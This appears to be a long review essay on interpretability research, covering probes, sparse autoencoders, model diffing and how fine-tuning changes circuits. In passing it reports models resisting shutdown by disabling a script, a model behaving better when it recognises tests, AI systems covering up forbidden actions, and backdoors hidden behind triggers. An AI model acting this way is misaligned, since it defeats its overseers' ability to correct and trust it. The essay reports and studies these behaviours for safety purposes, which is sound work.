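The researchers rely on proxy tasks to avoid fooling themselves about progress. Their real goals usually concern future models that nobody can study yet, so they choose a task with a result they can check on current models. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, one group can train a hidden aim into a model and ask another group to discover it. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the real goal.

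Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could pass its test and still miss careful deception. In one well-known exercise, investigators had to find a model's hidden aim. Their dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions needed only a good text search. Google DeepMind's team praises the exercise but doubts that such a search would work on a real case.

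The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, and gives an example from its own work. While solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals. The explanation may not cover every model, though, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

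Simple methods can also involve a model's internals. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders gave them nothing better. The direction may also have carried something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and his colleagues doubt this but say researchers should check for it.

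This standard counts against much of the work on circuits. The team leaves toy models and GPT-2 small off its list of promising places to explore because their quirks may not carry over to modern models. It expects stronger justification from anyone who uses them. It also says people should judge reverse engineering by its results on tasks, like any other method.

### What sparse autoencoders failed to do

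The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. The reconstructions became more accurate, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let people do.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a more practical test in 2025. They tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including requests disguised to get past its safety training. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation and learns the weights from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected a probe restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. If the features matched real concepts, the probe should pick up "danger" or "violence" and ignore accidental patterns in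 the training data.

Smith and colleagues used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different datasets, with disguises that were not in the training set. The test prompts included harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

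The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected them to do best. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

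Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. These probes scored about 0.001 lower than probes on the original activations on the training data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 lower after the extra training on chats. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered little for familiar prompts but more for unfamiliar ones.

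The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, which revealed that the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably also helped the ordinary probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could also detect flaws of this kind. When they tested probes on many datasets, adding autoencoder features to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve the results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline.

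Good reconstruction may therefore be a poor guide to whether the features are real. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

Google DeepMind's team had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, after its own probe results and other groups' negative findings on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The probe results are strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect concepts researchers can already label, but weaker evidence against using them to search for unexpected ones, since a linear probe needs labelled examples. Smith and colleagues make this distinction themselves and still recommend autoencoders for exploration. Comparing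 two models is often exploratory, so the failure on harmful requests doesn't show whether dictionaries are useful for model diffing.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team moved in the same direction a year later. Its main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

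One reason to judge interpretability by its uses is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who monitor them will need to read their activations.

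Another reason is the growing need to investigate misbehaviour. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. When investigators try to find out what led a model to act, its internals may contain evidence that the transcript lacks. The team still does basic science, including research on how models generalise from their training.

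The two companies' arguments conflict over how useful it is to read a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team recommends doing so early on, because it takes little effort and often works, but Lindsey expects it to work less well as models improve. If he is right, methods that use a model's internals will do best in more of these comparisons, even if those methods don't improve.

Lindsey's researchers also rely less on proxy tasks. According to Google DeepMind, he finds a measurable task useful as a final check but not much help before then. The research on whether models recognise tests began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered a model towards treating its situation as real. In a project on what makes up a model's assistant persona, researchers took a month or two to find anything they could measure.

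### The case for a full account

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the best-known argument for the ambitious goal the year before, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to a medical scan that would show most of what could be wrong with a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He argued that questioning a model can't rule out deception, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. He also argued that developers can discover ways around a model's safeguards only by stumbling on them, but might be able to block them all if they could see everything the model knows.

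Amodei wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027, but he would only bet on it doing so within five to ten years. At the time, researchers had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might have a billion concepts.

His argument is also about uses, since he wants the scan in order to diagnose and treat models. He differs from the pragmatists mainly over how complete the picture has to be. A safety case that depends on the absence of deception needs something close to a full account, because a partial one could miss the deception. Explaining a single incident requires much less.

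Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to Google DeepMind four days after its announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares testing a model from outside to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, which may mislead, while a debugger can reveal at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models. Knowing why a safety method works gives people a better chance of telling whether it will work on a new kind of system.

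Gao argues that practical tasks are not the only way to show progress. Reverse engineering has its own measures, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest of them, so there is plenty of room to improve. He points to OpenAI's sparse models, in which most weights are zero. About half a dozen channels and neurons in these models explain behaviours roughly as complex as the one explained by the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which needs 26 attention heads of 64 channels each and leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. The sparse circuits also keep working under a harsher test, which replaces everything outside them with its average value over ordinary text instead of over prompts for the task. But Gao concedes that randomly chosen neurons in these models are much harder to interpret, and that interpreting a specially trained model is not quite the same achievement as interpreting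 an existing one.

A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether the goal is coherent, arguing that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter added that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly objects that there may be no explanation of a terabyte of weights that is both faithful and short enough for a person to grasp. Nanda thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him.

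Chris Potts is more hopeful. He points out in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people designed neural networks and can inspect every part of them, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things even though they lack these advantages.

People also disagree about how discoveries happen. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone within ten years. Others replied that most progress is incremental. Google DeepMind's team accepts that curiosity may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue them, but thinks researchers' tastes already draw too many people to such work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that a field can't judge its work by both measurable results and understanding for long, because researchers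 who have a number to improve will neglect understanding, which is harder to measure.

The pragmatists have the better record so far, since prompts, probes and steering have repeatedly matched or beaten methods that took far more work. But that record comes from tasks whose answers researchers could check another way. Ambitious reverse engineering is most valuable for questions that have no such check, such as whether a capable model is concealing something, and current proxy tasks can only imitate those questions. It therefore seems reasonable to expect reverse engineering to pass practical tests, but too strict to abandon it because simple methods pass the easy ones.

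### Comparing models by their outputs

By this standard, a comparison of two models is useful if its result lets someone do or predict something. Google DeepMind's team cites a project it supervised, in which Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a base model with a version trained to reason at length. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. Large differences were rare and occurred mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over a step.

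The base model could continue such a sentence reasonably well once it was started, so the researchers had it write the answers while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) calls the approach constructive model diffing. Researchers rebuild the difference between two models from parts they understand and measure how much performance they recover. If they recover little, their description has missed something important.

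A comparison of internals should also work better than simply reading what the two models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways to automate that reading. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped the lists into general hypotheses. In the other, they passed the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's text. They then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

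The two methods predicted the differences about equally well. Both detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though the hypothesis applied to only 3.4 per cent of the new prompts. Only the first method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. Both also found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, such as a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

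Neither method looked inside the models being compared, because the autoencoder belonged to the third model. The tie is therefore not evidence that studying internals and studying outputs work equally well, though it is sometimes easy to misread that way. It shows that a sparse autoencoder adds little to what a language model finds by reading text.

Both methods failed on a model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. They detected only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed the assumption, and the model never stated it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have exposed the assumption, but they did not test this.

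Two other studies did compare internals with outputs. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an agent that saw activation differences identified what narrowly fine-tuned models had been trained for more than twice as often as an agent that could only question them. The comparison was fairly generous to the second agent, which could ask more questions and also received the models' ordinary answers to the 20 prompts used for steering. The second agent did very well on models trained for a word-guessing game, because their answers readily mentioned the game, so the advantage of seeing activation differences came from models whose answers did not readily reveal their training.

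Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, got a more even result with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They fine-tuned backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and compared it with the original by next-token probabilities, by activations and by weights. Each comparison produced ranked lists of words and was scored by how high a word for the hidden behaviour appeared.

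Comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. It can reveal changes that a reader of the finished text would miss, because a word can become more probable without ever appearing. But both this method and the comparison of activations failed on versions of the backdoors that left almost no trace on ordinary text. The best comparison of weights still worked on those versions, and across both kinds of backdoor it put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Other disguises defeated the weight comparisons but not the other two methods, so an auditor would want to use more than one. The auditor would also have to recognise the relevant word without knowing it in advance.

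Petrowitsch and colleagues included a control that most model-diffing studies lack. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models as in the backdoored ones, so it was detecting the phrase's presence in the training data rather than a backdoor.

### What outputs do not show

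These results suggest that comparing models' internals could be worth the effort when ordinary prompts rarely bring out a behaviour, as with the backdoors or the assumption about the user's gender, or when two models behave alike for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have scored perfectly on its alignment tests because training had made it safer or because it had learned to recognise tests, and it was impossible to tell which from the score alone.

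A convincing test would give two auditors the same time and computing budget but let only one of them look inside the models. It would include harmless fine-tuned models as controls and score both auditors on how well they predicted the models' behaviour on prompts neither had tried. Each of the studies above does part of this.

None of them compares circuits, and the test is harder for circuits because extracting them takes more work than subtracting activations. For example, anyone can see from its answers that the model stopped answering questions about picking locks. A comparison of its circuits with the base model's would have to predict something else, such as whether later training on an unrelated subject would undo the refusal, and be right more often than a guess based on the answers alone.

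## Evidence that fine-tuning adjusts existing circuits

Further training on an unrelated subject might undo a model's refusals, depending partly on how fine-tuning produced them. If fine-tuning only stopped the model from using its old circuits, a little more training might bring them back into use. If it rebuilt them, the old behaviour should be much harder to recover. Most early studies favoured the first possibility, finding that fine-tuning mainly changes when and how strongly a model uses its existing mechanisms.

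### A thin wrapper over old abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they could control, some compiled from known programs and others trained on strings from artificial grammars. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count a given letter in a string, usually "a", then fine-tuned it to count only "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model could answer correctly by counting "a" as before and adding one.

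Models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining seem to have used this shortcut, because they did well only on strings that fit the pattern. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the models could count "a" again and got worse at the new task. A linear probe could still recover the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned models' activations. Jain and colleagues call the small learned addition a wrapper because it changes the output of an existing ability without changing the ability itself.

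They found something similar in small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. One fine-tuned model put twists in 12 per cent of its stories, the same as a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of this training, the fine-tuned model put twists in 56 per cent of its stories and the control in 31 per cent. After 300 steps, the rates were 69 and 44 per cent. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably tiny. The training loss showed the same pattern, though, falling within 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

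Jain and colleagues inferred from their experiments that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on something else, but they did not test this on real safety training. The wrappers also depended on fine-tuning with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. At the higher of these rates, and with no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning did change a compiled model's attention patterns.

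### Running the base model's circuit in its descendants

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) also investigated whether fine-tuning creates a new circuit or improves the old one, this time in an ordinary language model, Meta's Llama-7B. Their task was entity tracking, or keeping track of which facts belong to which thing. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on these prompts from 66 to 82 per cent.

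They first traced the circuit in Llama-7B by path patching, working back from the output. This gave 90 attention heads, and 72 remained after they dropped those that contributed almost nothing. The heads form four groups:

- Structure readers gather information from the part of the text that describes the box.
- Position detectors use this to work out where in the list the right object is.
- Position transmitters carry that position to the last word of the prompt.
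- Value fetchers attend to the object at that position and copy it to the output.

Surprisingly, these heads pass on a position rather than the name of the object or the label of the box. The researchers tested this with pairs of prompts about different boxes. The answer was the third object in the first prompt and the first object in the second. They patched the heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second. If the heads carry a position, the model should then name the third object in the second prompt, and it mostly did when they patched the position detectors and transmitters.

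Prakash and colleagues then tested whether the same 72-head circuit worked in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. They replaced each remaining head's output with its mean and left all the MLP blocks in place. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
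| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with low-rank adapters | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. In both models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the original circuit alone did better than the full Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had improved either the circuit's attention heads or the MLP blocks, which the test left active.

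The old circuit did not account for all of the two arithmetic models' performance, however. A new circuit search in these models found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The old heads still accounted for most of the performance, and the added heads had the same functions as the old ones. Even if all 72 were among the 175, the Jaccard overlap would be only 72/175, or about 0.41, so a low overlap does not necessarily mean that fine-tuning replaced much of the circuit.

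### Patching activations from one model into another

Finally, Prakash and colleagues looked for the part of the circuit responsible for the gain. They introduced cross-model activation patching (CMAP), which uses two models and one prompt, whereas ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. They ran a prompt through a fine-tuned model and stored the outputs of one group of heads. They then ran the same prompt through Llama-7B, replacing the outputs of those heads with the stored ones.

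Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models, and patching the position transmitters also helped a great deal. The patching could easily have failed, since the two models might have encoded the same information differently.

The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs include any improvement in the heads and MLP blocks before them. Those outputs alone can't show that fine-tuning mainly changed the value fetchers' own weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore copies weights between models to look for a signal's source, and uses cross-model activation patching only to follow the signal after some component has written it. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) tests for a related problem by running a fine-tuned model's late layers after the base model's early layers as well as after its own. If a change in the late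 layers works only after the fine-tuned early layers, it depends on changes in those early layers.

A model patched with another model's activations is also a hybrid, and may behave like neither model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the base version of OLMo 2, an open model, scored −0.12 on the study's measure, and the fine-tuned version scored −0.50. Patching the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at layer 14 lowered its score to −0.59, below that of the fine-tuned model.

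### Toxicity after preference training

Fine-tuning often has to suppress a behaviour rather than improve one. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, training it on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, with every set of parameters keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means an identical direction.

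Each neuron in an MLP block has an input vector, which determines when the neuron is active, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues had identified 128 neurons whose output vectors point most strongly in a toxic direction, many of them promoting insults or obscenities. After DPO, these neurons would still promote the same words when active, but they were less active. Small changes across the earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activated them. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose back to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic ability without removing it.

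*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, showed that part of this account was wrong. The researchers set the toxic neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If DPO works by quietening these neurons, this should reproduce most of its effect, but across four models, including GPT-2 medium, it reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent. DPO had shifted all the MLP neurons slightly, so that just over half contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more. When the researchers copied over the new activations of the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell below DPO's level in two models and came close to it in the other two.

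The two sets of results are compatible, because amplifying seven neurons could restore toxicity even if DPO had not reduced it by suppressing them. The weights barely change and the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text, which supports the view that fine-tuning adjusts what is already there. But if a circuit is a small part of the model, a change spread over every MLP neuron is hard to describe as turning down a circuit.

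### Training on a circuit's own task

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object sentences and retraced the well-known circuit for this task at several points. The average logit difference between the right and wrong names rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 after three passes through the data, and to 26.8 after a hundred.

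They also ran the original circuit in the fine-tuned models. After three passes of fine-tuning, the heads that had joined the circuit accounted for 2.2 of its logit difference of 11.5. After a hundred passes, they accounted for only 0.41 of 26.7, so nearly all of the effect came through the original heads. The name movers attended less to the wrong name and wrote the right one more strongly. A backup head became an ordinary name mover, and the new heads duplicated the roles of existing heads. Oddly, the heads that push against the right answer also became stronger.

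The researchers then trained the model on wrong answers, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the average logit difference was −11.06. The name movers had begun to copy the repeated name, the heads that had suppressed the correct name now suppressed the repeated one, and the S-inhibition heads had lost nearly all their influence. The researchers found no new pathway. Further training on correct sentences restored the original mechanism.

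After fine-tuning, the model used mostly the same heads but followed a different procedure, since it now gave the name that occurs twice. Finding the same components before and after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, although Chhabra and colleagues describe the change as localised damage to an existing circuit.

### One circuit for several biases

These studies compared a starting model with a finished one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed a circuit through successive stages of training, using two families of models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, whose developers had released the intermediate versions. They studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt hints at a wrong option. They used four main kinds of hint, or cue:

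- a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- an example in which the same question has the wrong label

Gupta and colleagues call it caving when a model switches to the cued option. Researchers usually treat these as separate biases and often blame alignment training, because raters may prefer answers that agree with them.

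To find the heads responsible, they ran each question with and without its cue. They then patched one head at a time, replacing its output at the end of the cued prompt with its output on the uncued one, and ranked the heads by how many answers this corrected. In fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the top eight heads together reversed 69 to 92 per cent of held-out switches, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8 per cent. In the two models where they tested this, heads selected without one kind of cue still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the switches that cue caused. The biases seem to share a circuit, although in the larger Qwen-2.5-14B the top eight heads reversed only 44 per cent of switches. The highest figure, 92 per cent for Llama, is also slightly inflated because a fifth of the test cases had been used to select the heads.

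Some of the important heads, which the researchers call readers, attend mostly to the letter of the cued option. Others, called writers, have a large effect on the answer but mostly attend elsewhere. If alignment training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their old weights should remove it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu-3 8B. Query weights help determine where a head attends, and output weights determine what it writes. The model had chosen the cued option on 80 per cent of the test prompts, and with the old weights it did so on 81 to 82 per cent.

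To test whether copying weights could have a large effect, the researchers copied the first twelve layers of the fine-tuned model into the base model, which raised its rate from 21 to 90 per cent. The null result therefore means that the weights of these six heads do not account for the difference between the two models. But the copied heads still received their inputs from the fine-tuned model's other layers, so the six-head experiment can't show what they do in the base model.

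Another experiment gives good evidence that the base model already had a working version of the circuit. When the researchers put eight turns of ordinary conversation before the question, the Llama base model began to cave without further training. Patching the six heads reversed 53 per cent of the switches the conversation caused, compared with at most 7 per cent for random heads. However, almost all the effect came from the writers, and patching the readers alone reversed only 2 per cent.

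### How prompt format can invent a difference

Alignment training appears to add caving, even though base models already have these heads. Gupta and colleagues trace this apparent effect largely to the chat prompt format, which uses markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Four of the six base models they tested rarely answered correctly in this format, even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

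Both kinds of model can also read plain text, where the comparison often gives a different result. The table shows how often each model followed the cue on questions that both versions answered correctly without it.

| Model | Chat: base | Chat: aligned | Plain text: base | Plain text: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 62.2% | 69.9% | 62.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0% | 37.3% | 70.5% | 25.1% |
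| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 47.5% | 75.1% | 58.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.9% | 14.5% | 50.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 7.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19.4% | 77.4% | 33.1% | 43.0% |

Alignment training made Llama cave less in plain text, but seems to have taught it to cave in chat format. Only OLMo-2 caved more in both formats after training. Its increase in plain text was no longer statistically significant when the researchers scored the text it generated instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

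The same problem could affect any comparison of circuits. If a base model can barely do a task in the chosen format, the circuit extracted from it describes a behaviour the model hardly shows, and comparing that circuit with the fine-tuned model's may mostly measure the effect of the format. Researchers can guard against this by testing both models in a format they can both handle and on questions they both answer correctly.

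### What two hundred examples can do

To test how much training a base model needs before it follows cues in chat format, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model for 50 steps on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The model then chose the cued option on 86 to 94 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 80 per cent for the Tulu-3 model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads they had found in Meta's chat version of Llama accounted for much of this effect, since patching them reversed 54 to 73 per cent of the new switches to the cued option. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code instead increased cue-following nearly as much, but patching the heads then reversed only 37 to 58 per cent of the switches.

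Two hundred examples about other things could hardly have taught the model a new mechanism for following hints. More likely, they taught it to answer questions in chat format, and it was already susceptible to hints. The experiment with the eight turns of conversation supports this. On questions the base model answered correctly with or without chat markers, it gave in to the hint 46 per cent of the time when the eight turns had the markers and never when they didn't. That comparison covers only 41 items, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

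### Swapping attention between checkpoints

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. To track small changes, Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility, which is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option. Susceptibility rose between the DPO and reinforcement learning stages in 12 of 13 tests. On the main set of graded cues, it rose by about 7 percentage points in the two smaller models. The one test without a rise was on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, in which reinforcement learning had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8-billion-parameter version.

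To find out where the increase came from, they swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position draws on each earlier one. The researchers ran both checkpoints on the same prompt, then ran one of them again with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the first layer that contains a reader. Everything else used the checkpoint's own weights. They measured the result as

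M = (susceptibility with the swap − own susceptibility) / (other checkpoint's susceptibility − own susceptibility)

Suppose the cue adds 0.20 to the wrong option's probability in the DPO model and 0.28 in the reinforcement learning model. If the swap raises the cue's effect in the DPO model to 0.25, M is 0.05 / 0.08, or about 0.63. The actual experiment used user opinions as cues. M was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions in Tulu-3 8B and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2 7B, so the swap moved each model most of the way towards the other.

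Swapping attention in any six layers might have had a similar effect, so the researchers decided in advance that the middle layers had to move susceptibility more than twice as far as the strongest control, another set of layers without readers. OLMo-2 met this threshold, but Tulu-3 did not, because some of its random control sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer. Those sets moved susceptibility by 63 to 74 per cent of the difference, as much as the middle layers did.

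A second set of controls used 20 new random sets of layers for each model, avoiding the middle layers and all layers with readers or main writers. In all 80 results (two models, two directions and 20 sets), M stayed between −0.3 and 0.3. This is convincing evidence that the effect doesn't come from disturbing any six layers. But the new controls left out layer 17, which had caused the earlier failure, so they can't show that the middle layers matter more than that layer. In Tulu-3, swapping layer 17 alone moved about two thirds of the difference, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved almost nine tenths. The difference is more accurately described as passing through several parts of the circuit's region than as sitting in six particular layers.

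The difference between the checkpoints doesn't seem to come from the readers. When the researchers scaled only the readers' attention to the cue, Tulu-3's behaviour did not move towards the other checkpoint's, and OLMo-2's moved less than halfway. The middle layers already mattered before any fine-tuning. In the Llama base model, susceptibility rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.23 as the researchers increased these layers' attention to the cue from zero to four times its normal level. So reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened an existing route, largely by changing the input to the circuit's best-known heads.

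Gupta and colleagues list thirteen rules of this kind that their results did not meet. They recorded the rules in their own project log, which has no external timestamps, so readers have to trust the dates. But researchers who wanted to hide failures would be unlikely to publish this list.

### Other kinds of training

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026), which has the same first author, reached a similar conclusion about another behaviour. Models sometimes ignore evidence in the prompt when it contradicts what they have memorised. The researchers trained one small Qwen model in nine ways and checked whether it followed the prompt more often. DPO raised the rate from 59 to 96 per cent on data like its training data. Supervised fine-tuning on conflicting evidence helped moderately, and five kinds of reinforcement learning did little.

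In every trained model the researchers examined, at least seven of the eight most important heads were the same as before training. A related task that relied on memory shared none of these heads, so the overlap was specific to the behaviour. Before any training, the researchers had also estimated a direction in the starting model's activations that distinguishes following the prompt from relying on memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO-trained model cut the rate of following the prompt to 43 per cent on a standard test, compared with 70 per cent for a random direction of the same size. However, the model also more often gave neither the prompt's answer nor the remembered one. Adding the direction to the starting model recovered 35 per cent of DPO's gain without serious side effects.

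That leaves most of the gain unexplained, so this direction isn't the whole mechanism. The starting model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the heads and the direction may have formed then rather than during pretraining.

### Tasks the model could already do

All of this evidence comes from behaviours that the models could produce before fine-tuning. Llama-7B answered two thirds of the box questions, GPT-2 small nearly always chose the right name, and most of the base models caved readily in plain text. This is partly because researchers need a working circuit in the starting model before they can run it in the fine-tuned one, so they are likely to choose tasks for which there is already a circuit to preserve.

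Most of the tasks also have answers of a single word or letter. Gupta and colleagues patched the attention heads they had identified while models gave free-form answers to trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. In a small Gemma model, this reversed 16 per cent of the switches to the wrong answer, compared with up to 7 per cent for random heads. In Llama it reversed 7 per cent, barely more than the best random set. The shared circuit may therefore explain much less of the flattery in ordinary conversation than in multiple-choice tests.

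A model that fails at a task has no working circuit for fine-tuning to strengthen, although it may have parts that training could repurpose. Studies of harder tasks, which the model fails at before fine-tuning, have reported extensive changes in the edges that make up a circuit.

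## Evidence that fine-tuning rewires circuits

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspected that earlier studies had found little rewiring because the base models could already do the tasks. They therefore fine-tuned models on arithmetic that the base models mostly got wrong. The circuits kept most of their components, but many of the edges between them changed. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the indirect object study.)

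### Learning arithmetic

The main model was Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers. The tasks were addition and subtraction in five ranges of numbers, multiplication and division, continuing a sequence, finding a least common multiple, and evaluating a linear function. The base model got 46.9 per cent of additions and subtractions right with numbers up to 100, and 9.9 per cent with numbers up to 500. Fine-tuning all the weights raised these figures to 96.8 and 63.6 per cent.

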